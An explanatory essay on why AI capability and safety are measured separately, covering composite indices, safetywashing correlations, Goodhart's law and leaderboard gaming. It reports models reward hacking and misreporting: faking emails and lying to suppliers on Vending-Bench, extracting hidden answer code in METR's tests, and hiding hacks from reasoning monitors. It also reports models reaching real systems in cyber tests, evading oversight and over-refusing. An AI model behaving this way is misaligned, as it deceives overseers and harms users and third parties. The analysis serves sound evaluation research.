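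The index is much less informative about models with close scores. In the September data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 scored 162.5, 161.7 and 161.6, each with a 90% interval about 6 points wide. Their order could easily be wrong, and specific strengths matter more than such small gaps. Artificial Analysis' index has the same limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second there, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but does better than Fable 5.2 on tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

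An employer also cannot tell from a model's rank on the index whether it is good enough for the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

A forecaster can check whether a general capability index is enough to predict a given outcome, such as success on a certain kind of job, by plotting that outcome against the index for models released within a few months of each other. If the points lie close to a line, the index is enough. If one company's models fall consistently to one side of the line, as Claude models did on SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast also needs a measure of the specific ability.

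## Why are capability and safety measured separately?

A general capability index works because most capability scores rise and fall together, as if one general factor lay behind them. If safety scores rose and fell with them, a single number could cover both. People who track AI usually measure the two separately, and there are four main arguments for doing so. In these arguments, "safety" sometimes means a model's tendencies, such as whether it misleads users, and sometimes the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

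### Some safety scores mostly measure capability

A safety score is useful in a composite only if it adds information that the capability scores lack, and many safety benchmarks seem to add little. If so, including one in a capability index mostly counts capability twice, and a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities.

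The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of z-scores on twelve capability benchmarks. The weights came from principal component analysis, and the score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then compared this score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order. Higher safety scores always meant safer models, so 100% means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% means that one order is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

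The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, which is a baseline for the results below. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
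| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, for research on supervising stronger AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | language tasks with typos and misleading edits | 65.5% | 69.2% |
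| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | language tasks with stronger edits | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | resisting jailbreaks found by optimisation | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
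| BBQ Ambiguous | avoiding bias when a question lacks the facts to answer it | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
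| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. Scores on ETHICS, for instance, correlate more strongly with the capability score than capability benchmarks usually correlate with one another. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how a model behaves. More capable models did worse on both behavioral tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may generally track capability more than tests of behavior do, but they warn against assuming this without checking each test.

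The effect on a composite is easy to work out. Suppose a builder averages the z-scores for capability and one safety benchmark, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$. Capability's influence on the total, as Paruolo and colleagues measure it, is then

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

if we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one. With ETHICS as the safety benchmark, that is 91%, so the total would be a capability score in all but name. With Sycophancy it is 17%, because the two scores mostly cancel out.

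The same mixing can happen inside a single benchmark. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better, and which is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. One model might always be 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the MMLU exam, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

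A high correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark measures capability, because developers with the money to train stronger models may also do more safety training. However, Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to chat and refuse requests. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability among these models, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. A better objection is that even a correlation of 82% leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained. A capable model can still do badly on such a test, which its users would want to know.

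These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Some standard tests are now too easy to show much about whether capability and safety are correlated in later models. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite of five safety tests, so any correlation with capability would depend on very small differences in score. Harder conditions separate models better. On a trial version of the AILuminate benchmark, most models rated "good" or "very good" in normal use, but nearly all of them scored lower under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more.

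### A skill can be a benefit and a hazard

The builder of a weighted sum has to decide whether a higher value of each indicator counts as better or worse. Correct answers on WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, count against a model because the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. GPQA also covers biology and chemistry, but correct answers there count in the model's favor. A composite that included both would add points for some knowledge and subtract points for closely related knowledge.

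Whether a skill should raise or lower a composite score depends on who can use it, and when. Early in 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was very good at finding security flaws. *Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger thezvi, says that releasing it to everyone would have given attackers ways into nearly all major software, so Anthropic first offered it to security firms that could fix the flaws. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had models of this class in February but released them generally only in June, with stronger safeguards. He believes many companies secured their systems in between. A test of hacking skill would have given much the same result in either month, although a general release in February would probably have done more harm.

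If each point of skill brings benefit $b$ through defenders and harm $h$ through attackers, the correct weight on the skill is $b - h$. In an invented example, $b$ is 3 throughout. If only defenders have the model, $h$ might be 0 and the weight +3. If the model is released to everyone immediately, $h$ might be 5 and the weight −2. After defenders have fixed the worst flaws, $h$ might be 2 and the weight +1, so no fixed weight is right in all three situations.

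A capability can still be scored as good or bad for one particular use. A bank whose security team wants to test its own systems can reasonably count hacking skill as a benefit, just as doctors weigh a drug's effects for a given patient. But a published index has many kinds of readers, and its builder can't know each reader's situation. It is safer to report the skill without scoring it as good or bad, and to measure the safeguards against misuse separately.

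Safeguards also need more than one measure because they have drawbacks. Amodei writes that Anthropic's biology filters miss very few dangerous requests but in doing so block many legitimate ones.

### Harm requires several things at once

Some of the worst risks would come from an AI system deliberately doing something harmful. For that to happen, the system has to be able to do it, has to try, and has to get past the safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, separates these under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. If any one of the three is absent, there is no harm, however large the others are. A weighted sum doesn't have this property. A product does:

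$$H = c \times t \times u$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the system would succeed at a harmful act if it tried and nothing stopped it, $t$ is the chance that it tries, and $u$ is the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose two systems, J and K, have the following values, and a later version of each differs only in having a $c$ of 0.9.

| System | Ability ($c$) | Tendency ($t$) | Safeguard failure ($u$) | Chance of harm now | Chance of harm in the later version |
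|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 18% |
| K | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% | 2.25% |

J and K are equally safe today, but J is safe mainly because it is weak, and K because it rarely tries to do harm. When both become more capable, J's risk rises ninefold and K's barely changes. A single safety rating of 2% for each would not show this difference.

The example also shows why no fixed weight on tendency could work, since the same change in tendency has a larger effect in a more capable system. Lowering J's tendency by 0.1 would reduce the chance of harm by 0.4 percentage points now, but by 3.6 points in the later version.

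#### A low rating and its grounds

Real risk assessments can have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely. It makes separate claims about whether Anthropic's models have strong hidden capabilities, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards.

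On those grounds, the models resemble J more than K. The verdict of "low" is likely to expire as capabilities grow, unless tendencies and safeguards improve in the meantime. Had the reviewers relied mainly on the models' good tendencies, the same verdict might have lasted for several generations of models. A forecaster who recorded only the word "low" would have no way to tell these cases apart. (The review was a light one, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.)

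The evidence for a rating can also weaken while the rating stays the same. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

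Accidents in testing show how the factors combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had the necessary skill, and the tests gave them a reason to attack. They were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If internet access had been blocked, the same skill and behavior would have affected only the simulation.

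#### Can a product be a composite?

One could reply that a product is also a single number, and that taking logarithms turns it into a sum, since $\log H = \log c + \log t + \log u$. Expected harm is arguably the number that matters most to anyone managing risk, and insurers routinely estimate similar quantities.

In principle this is right, but the formula needs actual probabilities, and benchmark scores aren't probabilities. Nobody has a long record of catastrophic acts by AI systems from which to estimate $t$, as insurers have for car accidents. The factors also affect one another. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned aims, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. If J's greater ability also raised its $u$ from 0.4 to 0.6, its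 risk would be 27% instead of 18%.

The formula also leaves out accidents, which need no harmful intent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may cause fewer accidents. But people also trust such models with more important work. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought Mythos could be both its best-aligned model so far and the one whose failures were most dangerous.

### Which is improving faster?

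A forecaster needs to know whether safeguards will be ready before the capabilities they are meant to control. A combined score can't show this, because it can rise at the same rate whether capability and safety are both improving or only capability is. Measuring them separately matters only if they can diverge for long, and there is some reason to expect that they will.

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which may speed up some kinds of research more than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration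 to AI itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even METR's Ajeya Cotra wants far more concrete evidence.

The estimate concerns how well models do "well specified tasks", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, not how fast safety is improving. In September, while METR was still at work, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Judging whether they are catching up also requires an estimate of how fast safety is improving.

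#### Tracking safety research against capability research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They think safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. An AI researcher can run a coding test to see whether a change helped, but a model that hides its misbehavior may look safer without being safer. They recommend that companies use three of the metrics to compare the two kinds of research.

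| Metric | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | progress on safety research tasks against progress on capability research tasks | most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone, and both together | the same, with people's results as a baseline | skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on how skilled they are |
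| Staff surveys | the speed-up that safety teams report against the one that other teams report | people may misjudge how much AI helps them |

Surveys are the easiest place to start. Suppose AI tools let capability teams work twice as fast as before and safety teams 1.25 times as fast. After four years, the capability teams would have done eight years' work at the old pace and the safety teams five, a gap of three years' work. The first metric would help check the staff's impressions, but someone would have to write more tests of safety research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

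Chan and colleagues also ask whether people can still supervise the research. They define an *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Several metrics are relevant to this gap, including how often company monitoring catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage experiments, how many defects survive human review, and how often AI systems try to subvert research without being told to. If automated research is unreliable, a reported speed-up in safety work may not be real. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its models increasingly do research meant to improve safety, and that misaligned behavior could compromise that research.

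Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues admit that outsiders might struggle to verify the figures. Most of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so any warning may come too late to act on.

Comparing the growth of safety and capability in points runs into the same exchange-rate problem as adding them, because a point of safety isn't the same size as a point of capability. Chan and colleagues' metrics partly avoid this because one can compare each kind of research with its own past pace, as in "twice as fast as before", which needs no shared unit. But such a comparison can't show whether safety is good enough, since safety research could double its pace and still be years behind. Chan and colleagues also mention that faster safety research could encourage people to take more risks if they believe safety is under control.

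### Is there a clear line between them?

All four arguments assume that one can tell a capability measure from a safety measure, but in practice the two overlap. A model can't answer a question about drug interactions and refuse a request for a poison if it can't tell them apart, and it can't correct a misconception if it doesn't know the facts. Safety is therefore partly a capability, and a high correlation between the two measures may reflect a real connection.

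How much the separation matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone deciding whether to use a model for medical advice should care about its rate of false statements, whatever causes them. But judging whether a developer's safety work succeeded requires knowing how much better the model does than its capability would predict. If models of a given capability usually score 70% on a truthfulness test and a new one scores 78%, the extra 8 points are better evidence of safety work than the 78%. Testing the same model with and without a safety method also isolates the method's effect. Ren and colleagues recommend building tests that are uncorrelated with capability from the start, because they find that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

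Where to draw the line between capability and safety is also a choice. GPQA was designed for research on supervising AI systems that outperform people, but Epoch AI's index now uses it as an ordinary capability benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another with enough. The second set was meant only as a comparison for the first, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety result.

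Ren and colleagues define safety research as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. That makes sense for deciding what to fund, because developers will probably fix the other problems anyway as they build stronger models. It makes less sense for a regulator, who has to deal with a dangerous fault even if the next model won't have it. The definition also guarantees part of the conclusion, since anything that rises with capability no longer counts as a goal of safety research. An index builder has to choose some rule for separating safety from capability, but can publish that rule and apply it to every test.

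#### Safety has several dimensions of its own

The correlations reported by Ren and colleagues suggest that safety should not be reduced to one number either. As models became more capable, their ETHICS scores would rise and their WMDP scores would fall, so an average of the two might hardly change. Even an index confined to risk, such as the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, requires a decision about which measures to combine.

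Stanford HAI's 2026 report collects evidence that improving one such dimension can make another worse. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. No method improved all four dimensions. Adding noise during training, so that nobody could identify individuals in the data, improved privacy on all four sets, but it reduced fairness and explainability, and accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. The fairness methods worked only on the data with the greatest demographic imbalance. Training on more varied images to improve robustness had the fewest side effects, though it slightly reduced privacy and fairness.

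Wasif and colleagues (2025) found that privacy protection can harm some hospitals' results more than others'. They studied a method that lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing patients' scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered the model's accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data were affected most, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two other methods, which used encryption instead of noise, kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. So at least some of these trade-offs depend on the method, and people can reduce them by using more computing power.

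Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared eleven language models on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic output. GPT-4 scored highest on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B scored highest on avoiding toxic output (0.98). Mistral 7B was among the more robust models but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output. These results show that models have different strengths, but they are weaker evidence of a trade-off than an experiment in which improving one dimension worsens others. The image and hospital studies are experiments of that kind, but they cover narrow tasks, so they don't establish how large the trade-offs are in today's general-purpose models.

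The conflict is easy to see in how current models refuse requests. A model can get a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests by refusing everything. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 against relying on refusal rates alone. A model that declines to talk to someone in a suicidal crisis would do well on such a test but leave that person without help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Averaging the two rates would give the same score, 50%, to a model that refused every request and a model that refused none.

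## How does a single score reward gaming?

A total can mislead readers even if nobody tries to influence it, but once sales, funding or reputation depend on it, companies also have a reason to raise it by the easiest means available. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) repeats the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". A test score is informative as long as having the ability is the usual way to get a high one, and a reward gives companies a reason to look for other ways. Gaming is deliberate, unlike the overlap that makes some safety scores rise with capability.

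### Effort goes where points are cheapest

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer rewards them at different rates. With two tasks, the employee's pay is

$$\text{pay} = \beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed wage, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results on the two tasks, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rates of pay for those results. The employee works on each task until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort. If the tasks compete for the same time, a higher rate for one draws effort away from the other. If the employer can't measure the second task, its rate is zero, and a strong reward for the first can lead the employee to stop working on the second. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may leave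 less time for creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can then be better than any bonus, even if the test scores are accurate, provided that teachers would do some of both kinds of work without a bonus.

The weights in a composite act like the pay rates. If a point on dimension $i$ costs $k_i$, each unit of budget spent on that dimension adds $w_i / k_i$ to the total. Suppose system B scores 60 on both dimensions and its developer has a budget of 30, with a capability point costing 1 and a safety point costing 3. With equal weights, a unit of budget adds 0.5 to the total if spent on capability and about 0.17 if spent on safety. The developer could also train B on questions resembling those in the safety test. This would raise the safety score at a cost of 0.5 per point, without changing how B behaves elsewhere.

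| How the developer spends the 30 | Capability | Safety score | Actual safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All on capability | 90 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| All on safety | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 20 on practising the safety test, 10 on capability | 70 | 100 | 60 | 85 |

Spending the whole budget on capability raises B's total by 15, while spending it on safety raises the total by 5. Putting everything into capability really does make B more capable, so it isn't gaming, but it leaves nothing for safety, even though safety has half the weight. Practising the test, which is gaming, raises the total by 25.

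The builder could choose weights that offset the difference in costs. With weights of 0.25 for capability and 0.75 for safety, a unit of budget adds 0.25 to the total whether it goes to improving capability or safety. But the builder rarely knows a developer's costs, and they change as methods improve. The new weights also make practising the safety test more attractive, since each unit spent on it adds 1.5 instead of 1.

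In practice, improvements usually cost more once a developer has used up the easy ones, so the split would be less extreme. If the cost of each further point grows in proportion to the points already gained, and a safety point always costs three times as much as a capability point at the same gain, then under equal weights the developer would spend three quarters of the budget on capability.

### How China kept its rank in Doing Business

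The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a firm. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, lawyers hired by the Bank describe how Bank staff changed China's result (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). China had ranked 78th in the previous edition. Its score had since improved, but similar countries had improved more, so the final draft of the 2018 edition put it 85th. At the time, the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms.

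Staff first considered changing the method. Adding data from Hong Kong, which ranked 5th on its own, would have moved China up to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would also have raised the ranks of similar countries. A small group of managers then looked for data points they could reasonably question and change with the least damage to the rest of the report. One was China's score for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so giving it more credit would help only China. The group also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes. The three changes raised China's score by almost one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

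The people who changed the data worked for the index's publisher, so this isn't the textbook case of Goodhart's law. Machen and colleagues don't allege improper conduct by any government. But the pressure was about the overall rank, so the managers could choose whichever components were easiest to change. Someone who wanted a better result only on the paying taxes component would have had to change the tax data, where tax experts could have checked it. The ranking was also easy to change because scores were close, and a difference of less than one point was worth seven places.

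Staff made similar changes in the 2020 edition. Jordan ranked first and Saudi Arabia second on the draft list of most improved countries, and a manager told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check showed that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 after several reviews of the data (World Bank, 2021). The economist Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. Niepelt reports in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* that Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the investigation's findings about her role.

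### The best of 27 on Chatbot Arena

A company can also raise its score by taking the test many times and publishing the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into one score per AI model. The score has no stated weights, but each vote combines a user's views on accuracy, tone, length and formatting.

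Singh and colleagues examined data from about two million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. From January to March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic labs had none.

Choosing the best score produces a bias even if every variant is identical, because each score includes some luck. If $N$ identical variants have a true score of $\mu$ and random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected best score is

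$$\mu + e_N\,\sigma$$

where $e_N$ grows with the number of tries. For normally distributed errors it is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, a company that submits 27 identical variants will, on average, publish a score 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

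The size of this effect is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that new votes gradually remove it. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, while one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

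LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little. The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, though, because the random differences within them are what a company exploits when it picks the best of many scores. (Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.)

New votes also can't correct for a variant that suits the voters but is no better for other purposes. LMArena said it was good that testing helps companies find their best models, which is true if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But the Llama 4 model that Meta entered in 2025 was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that LMArena would change its own rules.

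The operator, now called Arena, has since done so. Under its rules as of April 30, 2026, published as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels a privately tested model's score preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. Arena also lists the models it has retired.

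These rules address luck and substituted models, but companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw those they don't like. Singh and colleagues had called for publishing every variant's score and limiting private tests, for instance to three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, includes neither measure.

### What a second measure can reveal

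AI systems can also find ways to raise a score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the startup Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business and scores it only on the money left at the end. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third, according to the Russian news report *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). Andon Labs found that the model had faked confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. In its reasoning about one refund, the model wrote that paying would reduce the final balance and therefore the score. The final balance alone would not have distinguished this behavior from good management.

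#### One model, three capability estimates

Cheating can also make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

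| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Epoch AI roughly equates each doubling with 5 index points, so this gap is about 23 points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

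None of the three ways of scoring cheated attempts measures capability alone. Counting them as failures can underestimate capability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding answers instead of working them out. Leaving them out removes the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR considers none of the resulting figures robust, and it relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

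Publishing a cheating rate beside the time horizon would warn forecasters not to use 11.3 hours as an ordinary data point, though it would not provide the missing capability estimate. The cheating rate is also uncertain, since METR believes it depends partly on how the prompts and instructions are worded.

#### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A measure of cheating can itself become a target. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the full account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

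- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the run was small and the size of the effect may differ in a larger one.

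Someone who counted only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement. But if the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Even an index that included both measures could have wrongly shown an improvement, because the average of a 61% fall and a 26% rise is a fall of about 18%. Reporting the two figures separately shows that suspicious features rose while hacking-related words fell.

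#### Is less visible cheating good news?

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, monitored its internal use and told METR about incidents. METR reasoned that if these practices could catch cheating, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

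Newer models cheat less on at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. The test records what models do, so it is harder to pass by keeping quiet than a test that counts suspicious words. It still can't show whether a model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise the situation as a test. This is a practical concern because METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

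### Can people game a dashboard too?

Reporting scores separately doesn't remove the incentive to game each one. If a dashboard showed system B's safety and capability scores side by side, practising the safety test would still be the easiest way to raise the safety score. The inflated score would no longer raise a total, but it would be just as misleading to a reader who cared about safety.

A dashboard also gives companies more results to boast about. Suppose nine equally good companies take 17 independent tests and luck alone decides who comes first on each. Each company has an 86% chance of coming first on at least one test, compared with an 11% chance of coming first on a single total. The first figure would be lower if the tests were correlated, but a company with enough measures to choose from can usually find one that makes it look good.

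Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 measures, and different models do well on different ones. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, while Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in prompts, with only 2.3% of those attacks succeeding. OpenAI and Google could therefore each advertise a result that is true and favorable to their own model.

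Developers can also make a model look better by choosing what to compare it with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. This is harder to do with a dashboard if an outside publisher fixes the measures and comparisons in advance and shows all the results together.

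A composite may protect safety better than a dashboard that nobody acts on. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, people put more effort into what is rewarded. If buyers look only at the capability column, safety has a weight of zero, whereas a composite with a large enough weight on safety would reward some safety work. The case for separate measures therefore depends on someone responding to the safety column. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest assigning easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people, so that strong rewards for the first don't take effort away from the second. An AI company could do this by giving its safety team a budget that capability teams can't draw on.

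### Measures that nobody gets rewarded for

An evaluator can detect gaming by comparing two measures of the same trait, one rewarded and one not. Suppose B's score on a public safety test rises from 60 to 80, but its score on a similar private test rises only from 60 to 63. Most of the 20-point gain is probably specific to the public test. The comparison works only if the two tests cover the same thing and are about equally difficult.

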